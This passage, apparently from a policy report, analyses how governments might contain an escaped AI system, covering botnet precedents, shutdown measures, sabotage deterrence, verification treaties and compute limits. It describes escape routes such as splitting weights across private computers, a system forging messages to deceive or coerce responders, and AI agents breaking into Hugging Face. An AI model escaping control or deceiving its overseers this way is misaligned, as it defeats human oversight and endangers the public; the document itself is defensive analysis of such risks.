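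Operations against botnets, networks of hijacked computers, show how far police cooperation can go. German police began investigating one botnet, Emotet, in 2018. In January 2021, police from eight countries took control of several hundred servers behind it. Three months later, they used its own update system to remove it from victims' machines, but it was back by November 2021.

In autumn 2020, US Cyber Command disrupted another botnet, TrickBot, and Microsoft obtained a court order against its servers. Microsoft said it and its partners had disabled 120 of the 128 servers they identified, but TrickBot's operators kept replacing them and stayed active into 2022. Neither measure could keep the network offline while people were free to rebuild it, and a sufficiently capable AI might do that rebuilding without human help.

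Whether the responders win depends on how quickly they remove copies and how quickly the survivors make more. Suppose there are 100 copies, and each survivor makes a new one every two days on average. If the responders remove half of them each day:

100 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 75 copies after one day

At that rate, fewer than one copy would be left, on average, after 17 days. If they remove only 30 per cent a day:

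100 × 0.7 × 1.5 = 105 copies after one day

The number then keeps growing. It holds steady if responders remove a third of the copies each day. These rates are invented, but they show why a fast, imperfect response in the first few days could do more than a thorough one a month later. Gruetzemacher describes a similar early period, when a capable system has escaped but still depends on a few machines that people can identify.

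Confirming success would be difficult even after a good search. If there were 20 copies and the searchers had a 99 per cent chance of finding each one, they would still have about an 18 per cent chance of missing at least one.

The system might also interfere with the people looking for it. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could persuade, deceive or coerce whoever would otherwise order a shutdown. For example, a forged message that a provider had already closed the system's account might delay a search. Responders would need a way to identify one another that the system couldn't access, such as phone numbers exchanged in advance.

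Armed force would add little here. If the other governments agree, their own police can enter the buildings. If one refuses, sending troops or attacking its servers would create a conflict with that country, which could be more dangerous than a few surviving copies.

### Copies on machines nobody has listed

In the hardest case, the system has spread to private computers whose owners don't know it is there. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere, because cutting the power is unlikely to stop an agent that can do so.

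Ordinary malware has survived this way for years. Starting in late 2008, the Conficker worm infected millions of Windows computers. An industry group blocked the internet addresses the worm used to receive instructions, but hundreds of thousands of machines were still infected more than five years later. Conficker was tiny, whereas the weights of a frontier model would fill many home computers.

Gruetzemacher imagines a system that gets around this by splitting its weights among many people's devices before it is caught. A small program would monitor the news for signs that officials were relaxing restrictions, then reassemble the model. He concedes the result might be extremely slow.

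A rough calculation gives an idea of how slow. The trillion-parameter model described earlier would need 33 top gaming cards, even before any working memory. Suppose each is in a different home, and passing data from one to the next takes 0.03 seconds:

33 × 0.03 ≈ 1 second for each token (a piece of text averaging about three quarters of a word)

A 500-word plan would take about 11 minutes to write, while a data centre could produce it in seconds. The copies could work on several plans at once, but each plan would still be slow. The delay would be a serious handicap in a fast attack, but the system could still wait, or earn money to rent better hardware. A smaller model that fits on one card would avoid the problem.

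Finding these machines would mean searching private homes and offices on an enormous scale. Police could ask antivirus companies and operating system makers to detect and remove the copies, as those companies do with malware. This would probably be the best first response, because their software is already on a very large number of computers, but it could be much less effective against a system that changed its own code.

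### The extreme measures

If ordinary searches failed, governments might consider measures that affect every computer in a region. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assessed three that the United States might be able to carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect: shutting down the internet, detonating nuclear weapons in space, and releasing AI tools to fight the rogue system. Gruetzemacher adds shutting down power grids. Both studies are preliminary, and they aren't independent, since Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper and builds on it.

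| Measure | Expected effect | Harm to civilians | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Internet shutdown** | Slows copying and separates the copies | Severe, and worse the longer it lasts | The internet has too many routes, and existing copies survive |
| **Grid shutdown** | Stops most computers in the area | Probably many deaths | Generators keep running, and stored copies survive |
| **Electromagnetic pulse** | Damages electronics and power lines | Potentially catastrophic | Buildings protect computers, and other states may retaliate |
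| **Defensive AI** | Finds copies, or starves them of computing power | Possibly modest, but very uncertain | The rogue system may win, or people may lose control of the defender |

Governments could try to shut down the internet by disrupting the systems that route data, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, or the buildings where networks connect. Vermeer thinks the directory may be the most practical target because it depends on 12 organisations, nine of which have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep copies of its entries, so most websites would stay reachable for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses directly. Disrupting the routing system would require controlling most of the large network companies at once, and many of them are foreign.

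Physically disconnecting the internet would be more reliable if anyone could complete it, but there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchanges and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but not all of it.

In July 2022, a failed update at the Canadian telecom company Rogers cut off more than 12 million customers for about a day. Many could not reach emergency services, and debit card payments failed across the country. A deliberate worldwide shutdown of the internet would do far more damage, and would stop responders from using it to coordinate the search for the system.

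A planned blackout could stop copies of the AI on home computers and in small offices without anyone having to find them. It would also cut off heating, water pumps and home medical equipment. During a winter storm in February 2021, about 4.5 million Texas homes lost power, and the state counted 246 deaths from the storm. That crisis lasted days and affected part of one country, while a blackout to contain an AI might have to cover several continents and last until searchers had checked the machines.

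The system's weights would remain on disk through a blackout. Large data centres would also keep running on their generators for a while, so home computers might shut down before the hardware best able to run the model did.

**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear explosion in space can send out a pulse that overloads electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, the result would be uncertain. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the pulse inside to about a tenth of its strength, so the computers in a data centre might survive while the power lines outside failed.

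Other nuclear states might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be a viable option, and that cutting the power would be better where authorities can identify specific targets. A pulse is excessive against a known data centre and unreliable against unknown ones, so it has very little use.

Vermeer describes two kinds of defensive AI. "Digital vermin" would spread through computers and use up the processing power that the rogue system needs, while a "hunter/killer" AI would find copies of the system and delete them. He thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other measures, although nobody has built one for this purpose. A defender could use whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to steal computing power. But a defensive AI would need many of the same abilities as its target, including the ability to break into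 computers. A kill switch would help people control it, but would also give the rogue system something to attack.

Well-intended defensive software can still cause harm. In 2003, someone released a worm called Welchia that removed another worm, Blaster, and tried to install Microsoft's fix. Welchia generated so much traffic that it disrupted Air Canada's check-in systems and a US Navy network. An AI defender would be much harder to predict than Welchia, which could do only what its author had programmed it to do.

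Vermeer suggests using the measures in layers, with defensive AI tools first, then an internet shutdown to limit further spread, and an electromagnetic pulse only as a last resort. The order matters because the AI tools also need networks to reach their targets.

### How sure a government would need to be

Simple arithmetic would recommend these measures on alarmingly weak evidence. Suppose a grid shutdown would kill 100,000 people and have a one-in-five chance of stopping an AI that would otherwise kill a billion. If p is the probability that the threat is real, the shutdown saves lives on average when:

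0.2 × p × 1 billion > 100,000

p > 0.0005, or one in 2,000

A government that followed this rule could black out a country over what was almost certainly a false alarm. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably. The formula also assumes that a failed shutdown would not weaken people's ability to fight the AI, but a long blackout might weaken it greatly. Vermeer raises this objection to an electromagnetic pulse, which could cripple the power and communications people would need to fight back.

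Gruetzemacher would therefore require extremely confident verification and approval at the highest political level before a widespread infrastructure shutdown. He admits such confidence may not come quickly. More practically, he suggests reducing the damage a shutdown would cause, for example with reserves of food, medical supplies and spare power equipment. These would also be useful in storms and wars, so governments could justify them without believing a rogue AI was likely.

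### What governments have prepared

Participants in the RAND exercises said the United States had not done the thinking or built the capabilities needed to identify compromised systems and shut them down. Their comments were unofficial, the scenario was deliberately extreme, and a classified plan could exist without some of them knowing.

A 2016 presidential directive made the FBI responsible for investigating major cyberattacks, the Department of Homeland Security for helping victims, and the national intelligence director's office for intelligence support. That division of labour would also suit the early stages of a rogue AI incident, but it was designed for attacks by humans, whom the FBI could eventually arrest.

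Homeland Security's cyber agency held its first exercise with companies on an AI security incident in June 2024, and in January 2025 it published a guide for sharing information about such incidents. Both mainly concerned attacks on or through AI systems. They could speed up detection and attribution, but neither was a plan for dealing with a system that nobody controls.

The name of Trump's Super Intelligence Force sounds military, and Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) reports that Trump had said he would model it on the Space Force, a branch of the armed forces. But the body he announced in October is a task force whose report is due around the beginning of February 2027. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says it will review how people report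 AI breaches and hacks to the government. The task force could also produce a plan for stopping a runaway system if its leaders decided that this was part of their job.

Wasinger and Yang (2026), in *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, call for such a defence. They argue that the debate over safety and innovation is unlikely to be resolved. If they are right, a last-resort defence has the advantage that people can support it without first agreeing on how fast AI should advance.

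The annual defence law for 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, including systems more advanced than any that exist now. A committee can write a strategy, but responding to a dangerous system would also require a named commander, a budget and people who had practised the response.

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that a Chinese national emergency plan released in February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. Listing them means officials should watch for them, but it doesn't show that anyone can stop one.

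### Where force would help

Suleyman's remark implies that the military could stop a system that other institutions could not. Mark Beall, who formerly worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, is more pessimistic. In his speech *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall (2025) said of an escaped superintelligence that "no army can defeat it", but he didn't explain why this would be true of every such system. Judging either claim requires knowing where the system runs.

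Suleyman's claim is too strong if the system is held by a company in a known building. Marshals and a few engineers could shut it down, and soldiers would matter only if somebody used force to keep the marshals and engineers out. But his claim may be too optimistic if copies are scattered across unknown machines, because an army can't seize hardware that nobody has found. The military measures with the widest reach would do enormous harm and might still miss some copies.

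Force would be more useful in a few cases between these extremes. A system might use armed drones or robots to keep engineers out of its data centre, or an armed group might be protecting it. Troops could clear the way, but the engineers would still have to shut the system down. Cyber units could also attack copies on foreign servers, although TrickBot's recovery suggests they would need to repeat the attacks.

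As the system spreads, the response also becomes less like a raid and more like disease control, with searches, quarantines and repeated checks over months. Most of the useful preparations are fairly cheap but must be made beforehand: contacts at every large cloud company, engineers on call, and an agreed rule for when to use them. In July, nine days passed between the start of the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were responsible. At the invented growth rate used earlier, a single copy would have become about 38 in that time if nobody was removing copies.

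## Would a halt hold if developers elsewhere carried on?

A government can order its own developers to stop, but not those in other countries. Opponents of a halt therefore argue that it would only hand the lead to a rival, which in Washington usually means China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in AI talks with Beijing, says American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that President Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails for the same reason.

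This is the two-company example with countries in place of companies. The argument is most convincing if the danger is what a rival would do with a powerful system that works as intended. It is less convincing if the danger is that a system will escape control, because an American system that escaped could harm Americans no matter which country was ahead.

### What a national halt would still achieve

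Suppose an American project and a Chinese one each have a 10 per cent chance of escaping control and causing a catastrophe, and the two chances are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19 per cent

Halting the American project cuts this to 10 per cent. The halt would do no good only if the Chinese developers responded by taking so many more risks that their own chance rose to 19 per cent. They might instead take fewer risks, since a developer with nobody to catch has less reason to hurry. These figures are invented, and they leave out what China might do with the lead, which is what worries Bessent.

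A country that is ahead can also stop for a while without falling behind. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. A first order under the FRONTIER Act lasts 45 days, so if every American developer stopped for that long, the country would lose about a fifth of its lead. Halting one company would reduce the lead much less. While Anthropic's models were offline in June, OpenAI and Google carried on, so the national lead was at little risk.

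Rivals may also slow down when the leader takes its model offline, because they can no longer train their own models on its answers.

A halt at home makes an agreement abroad more plausible, because a rival government has little reason to believe a promise to stop dangerous development from a government that has never managed to stop one of its own developers.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

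*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), proposes a way to restrain a foreign project without its government's consent. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Schmidt used to run Google. Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time and is now Meta's chief AI officer.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state would be in danger if a rival came close to building AI far more capable than people. The rival might lose control of the system or use it to dominate everyone else. Either way, the threatened state would have a reason to sabotage the project first. If every state expects sabotage, none should try to race ahead. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because the victim could still destroy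 the attacker.

A state could start with espionage, for example by reading a company's internal messages. It could then turn to hidden sabotage, such as getting an employee to corrupt the training data, or making chips fail more often so that the finished model performs poorly. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply would come next, followed by missile strikes on the data centre or its power station, though according to the paper missiles would probably be unnecessary. As a last resort, the state could threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

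The paper also argues that a determined state could not protect its project. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies or hackers could still get in. The paper proposes that states agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that each would remain vulnerable.

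MAIM would apply to the United States as much as to China. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence because China would try to stop it before it succeeded.

### Would the threat work?

Much depends on whether a state can see what its rival is doing. Satellites can easily find a large data centre, but they can't show whether its operators are using the chips to answer customers' questions or to design a new model. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state could easily miss a breakthrough or attack in response to one that had not happened. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, was unsure whether the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold, and a foreign intelligence service would have to make the same judgement from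 stolen files.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that AI companies are easy to spy on, and that one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough for most of them. They add that the threat of sabotage would let states demand inspections, so nobody would have to rely on spying alone. Spying may be easy today, but a company that discovered it would tighten its security. The point about inspections is more useful, although it means that MAIM needs some of the same arrangements as a treaty.

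Sabotage also has to cause lasting damage. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant around 2009. Iran replaced them within months. An AI developer could restore its model from a backup even faster, although it would have to replace any lost chips. Better algorithms would make up for some of the lost chips. If developers need only a third as much computing each year as the year before to get the same result, a project that lost half its chips could do as much as before in less than eight months.

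A project can also be worth attempting even if sabotage usually works. Suppose it costs 10, success is worth 100, and the only penalty is losing the project. A state that expects sabotage to succeed 80 per cent of the time still gains on average:

0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10

The threat deters this state only if sabotage works more than 90 per cent of the time. Nuclear deterrence doesn't need such reliability, because losing a city is far worse than losing an investment. Hendrycks and colleagues claim only that sabotage could postpone superintelligence, and they don't expect the stand-off to last for decades.

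The threshold for an attack is also unclear. AI improves through many small steps, none as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion, an objection the forecaster Peter Wildeford made in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). The main concern in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large population of AI systems designs the next generation without people. But developers already use AI to help build its successors, and Anthropic has revised its own definition of dramatic acceleration twice in a year. Two hostile governments would find it harder to agree on a definition than one company does.

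The paper gives conflicting advice on avoiding escalation. It says each side must know that the other is ready to attack, so that nobody misreads an attack. But it also recommends disguising attacks as ordinary faults, which are common in training runs. A hidden attack may avoid a diplomatic crisis, but the victim gets no warning to stop. And a developer whose training run failed through bad luck might blame a foreign government, which could then face retaliation for something it hadn't done.

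Missile strikes would be far more dangerous. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, while its rival is still building the system. If both countries have nuclear weapons, the victim might treat the strike as the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest putting large data centres far from cities to limit casualties, but the world's largest cluster of them is already in the Washington suburbs.

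Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that states will have reasons to sabotage threatening projects whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy, and that imperfect deterrence is better than a voluntary pause nobody enforces. They are probably right that governments would consider sabotage. But a government can't count on sabotage to keep a rival's project stopped, and it would do little about a system that had already escaped. Corrupting a dangerous model or disabling its developer's monitoring might make an escape more likely.

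### An agreement that both sides could check

States could instead agree to stop together and let each other check that the others have complied. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how this could work, building on a draft treaty by Barnett's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. States would ban training runs above a set amount of computing. They would move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that could make the limit useless. People could keep using existing models that were not catastrophically dangerous.

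The counting would have to be very good. Barnett puts the number of chips needed to train a frontier model at 10,000 or 100,000. Suppose a country owns 5 million AI chips and inspectors account for 98 per cent of them:

5 million × 0.02 = 100,000 missing chips

Those chips might be enough for a secret frontier model. They would be hard to hide in one place because they would need 125 megawatts, at 10 kilowatts for every eight chips. If they were spread over fifty sites, each site would need only 2.5 megawatts. Training one model across distant sites has been difficult, but developers are getting better at it and some still publish their methods, so Barnett counts such training as a threat to any agreement.

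Inspectors would also have to know what the declared chips were doing. Ideally, equipment in the data centre would distinguish training a model from running one without revealing trade secrets. Barnett says this technology must get beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by a state. If it doesn't, each side could switch off its chips and let the other's inspectors confirm it, but then neither could use its chips for anything. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could examine a rival's code and report only whether it broke the rules. Each side would still need to be sure that the other had not tampered with the inspector.

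Military sites make a halt hard to verify, because even a state with no secret project has to prove that it has none. Barnett cites the START nuclear treaties as a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under them despite deep distrust. That is encouraging, but an AI model is harder to track than a missile because it can be copied onto a disk.

Hendrycks and colleagues are sceptical of a moratorium because armed forces want some of the abilities it would ban, such as hacking. They think states will break any treaty that has no verification and no threat of force behind it. Barnett also wants verification, thinks states must expect consequences for cheating, and accepts that these might include military force in extreme cases. The two plans therefore overlap a good deal, but under an agreed limit a government can tell whether it is complying,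 so it has a better chance of avoiding an attack than under MAIM.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

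They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed a human should always be involved in major military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control at all times.

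None of this limits what either country may build. The part most relevant to a future halt may be a plan that Bessent announced on 10 November to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. If the two countries tested models in similar ways, they would at least have a common basis for arguing about which ones were dangerous. The two countries set their second dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

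The value of the incident channel depends on details that are still unclear. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who will be at each end of the line. The channel might reduce a danger described by Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same article. If one country's AI agents got into the other's infrastructure, the first country's government would need to convince the second that it had not ordered an attack.

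The July break-in shows how difficult that could be. If OpenAI's agents had entered a Chinese power company instead of Hugging Face, Beijing could have called Washington at once, but for nine days nobody in Washington or at OpenAI would have known whose agents they were. An honest American official could only have promised to look into it. Whether Beijing believed him would have depended on the two sides' earlier dealings. That is a good reason for them to get used to talking before a crisis, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recommends.

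A treaty to halt AI development is a long way off. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that any kind of AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". But the American and Chinese governments disagree about much less than they did before they began talks on AI, and a serious accident could change their minds quickly. Barnett worries that a treaty might no longer work by then.

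### How governments could lose the option

Barnett lists 15 developments that could make it harder or impossible for governments to restrain AI, and judges how easily they could reverse each one. He considers five almost impossible to reverse: better algorithms, entirely new methods of building AI, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of a model that can survive without people. Governments can't make researchers everywhere forget a discovery, but most of the political obstacles are easier to reverse because a government can change its mind about policies such as inspections.

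Governments could still keep track of advanced AI chips, because a few factories make nearly all of them and most are in a small number of large data centres. Smuggling makes this harder because smuggled chips may leave no records. On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a congressional hearing that he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips, according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026).

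American policy may delay Chinese developers now but make them harder to control later. In November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres. Anews reports that the latest restrictions have slowed some Chinese models. But Alibaba says it is training its next Qwen model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. Barnett generally prefers that companies rent computing over the internet rather than buy chips, because rented chips stay in large data centres that governments can monitor. If a Chinese developer switches from rented Nvidia chips to domestic ones, American officials can no longer monitor its work or cut it off.

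The policy could still be worth it if China's chips remain poor. Bessent thinks they are probably many years behind. If he is wrong, the United States will have helped create a second supply chain, and any future agreement would have to cover it too.

Barnett recommends acting early because nobody knows where the point of no return is. He would start with fairly modest measures, such as finding out where the chips are, fitting new ones with location tracking, and making developers report what their models can do. These would be useful even to a government that never ordered a halt, so the uncertainty is a good argument for them. It is a weaker argument for banning research or training now, because the danger could also be far off.

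### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

A developer can lose control of a model even after a limited release. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take the copies down, but by then people had downloaded the weights and could share them directly with each other.

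A government could still make a published model harder to use by ordering popular sites to remove the file and cloud companies to refuse to run it. This would stop many businesses and casual users, but not a criminal group or foreign state with its own machines. Users can also remove the model's safeguards by training it a little further, and the developer can't repair their copies.

Deletion has a similar problem even before release. During training, a developer spreads many copies of the weights across different chips and saves further copies. A company that deleted them all could not prove it to a foreign government. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem, and thinks a developer that creates a catastrophically dangerous model should at least face continued monitoring.

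Open-weight models limit how long halting a closed model can keep others from getting the same abilities. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. If that gap still held, a six-month halt would lose much of its purpose after three months, unless developers of open models stopped too. The estimate is over a year old and relies on benchmark scores, which can make a model look more capable than it is in practice. Many leading open-weight models are Chinese, so an American order could not prevent their publication.

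China may have its own reasons to restrict its AI models. It has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained with sensitive data, Anews reports. If those controls covered published weights, they would close part of the gap left by a halt elsewhere, without a treaty.

### How long a computing limit would last

A limit on computing gets weaker as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Take a model that needs 5 × 10^26 operations to train today. The European Union's threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 operations, is 50 times lower. If the computing needed for the same ability falls by a factor of r each year, it will drop below the European threshold after:

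years = log(50) ÷ log(r)

At 3 times a year, this takes about 3.6 years. At 6 times a year, it takes about 2.2.

The same method shows when a very small group of chips could do the work. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen of them running at 40 per cent of that speed would perform about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year, about 1/2,500 of the number the original training run needed.

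| Yearly fall in computing needed | Falls below 10^25 operations | A year's work for 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| **1.8 times** | 6.7 years | 13.3 years |
| **3 times** | 3.6 years | 7.1 years |
| **6 times** | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| **60 times** | 1 year | 1.9 years |

It is very uncertain which row is right. Barnett cites estimates of yearly progress from 3-fold to 60-fold. A 2024 Epoch AI study, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, found that the computing needed halved about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. Halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold reduction each year. The table's figure of 1.8 comes from the slow end of the range, fourteen months.

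Past improvements may also be a poor guide to small training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that most of the measured gains came from changes that help large runs much more than small ones. If so, a developer with sixteen chips would take longer to catch up than the table suggests. But chips are improving, and a small developer can train its model on a stronger model's answers. Some models also become more capable when they run for longer on each problem, which a limit on training wouldn't prevent.

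If the compute needed to match a given model falls threefold each year, then in about a year and a half a new company could match today's 5 × 10^26 model without reaching the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26. Any law or treaty that relies on a fixed compute threshold would therefore need regular downward revision, which the Act would not allow.
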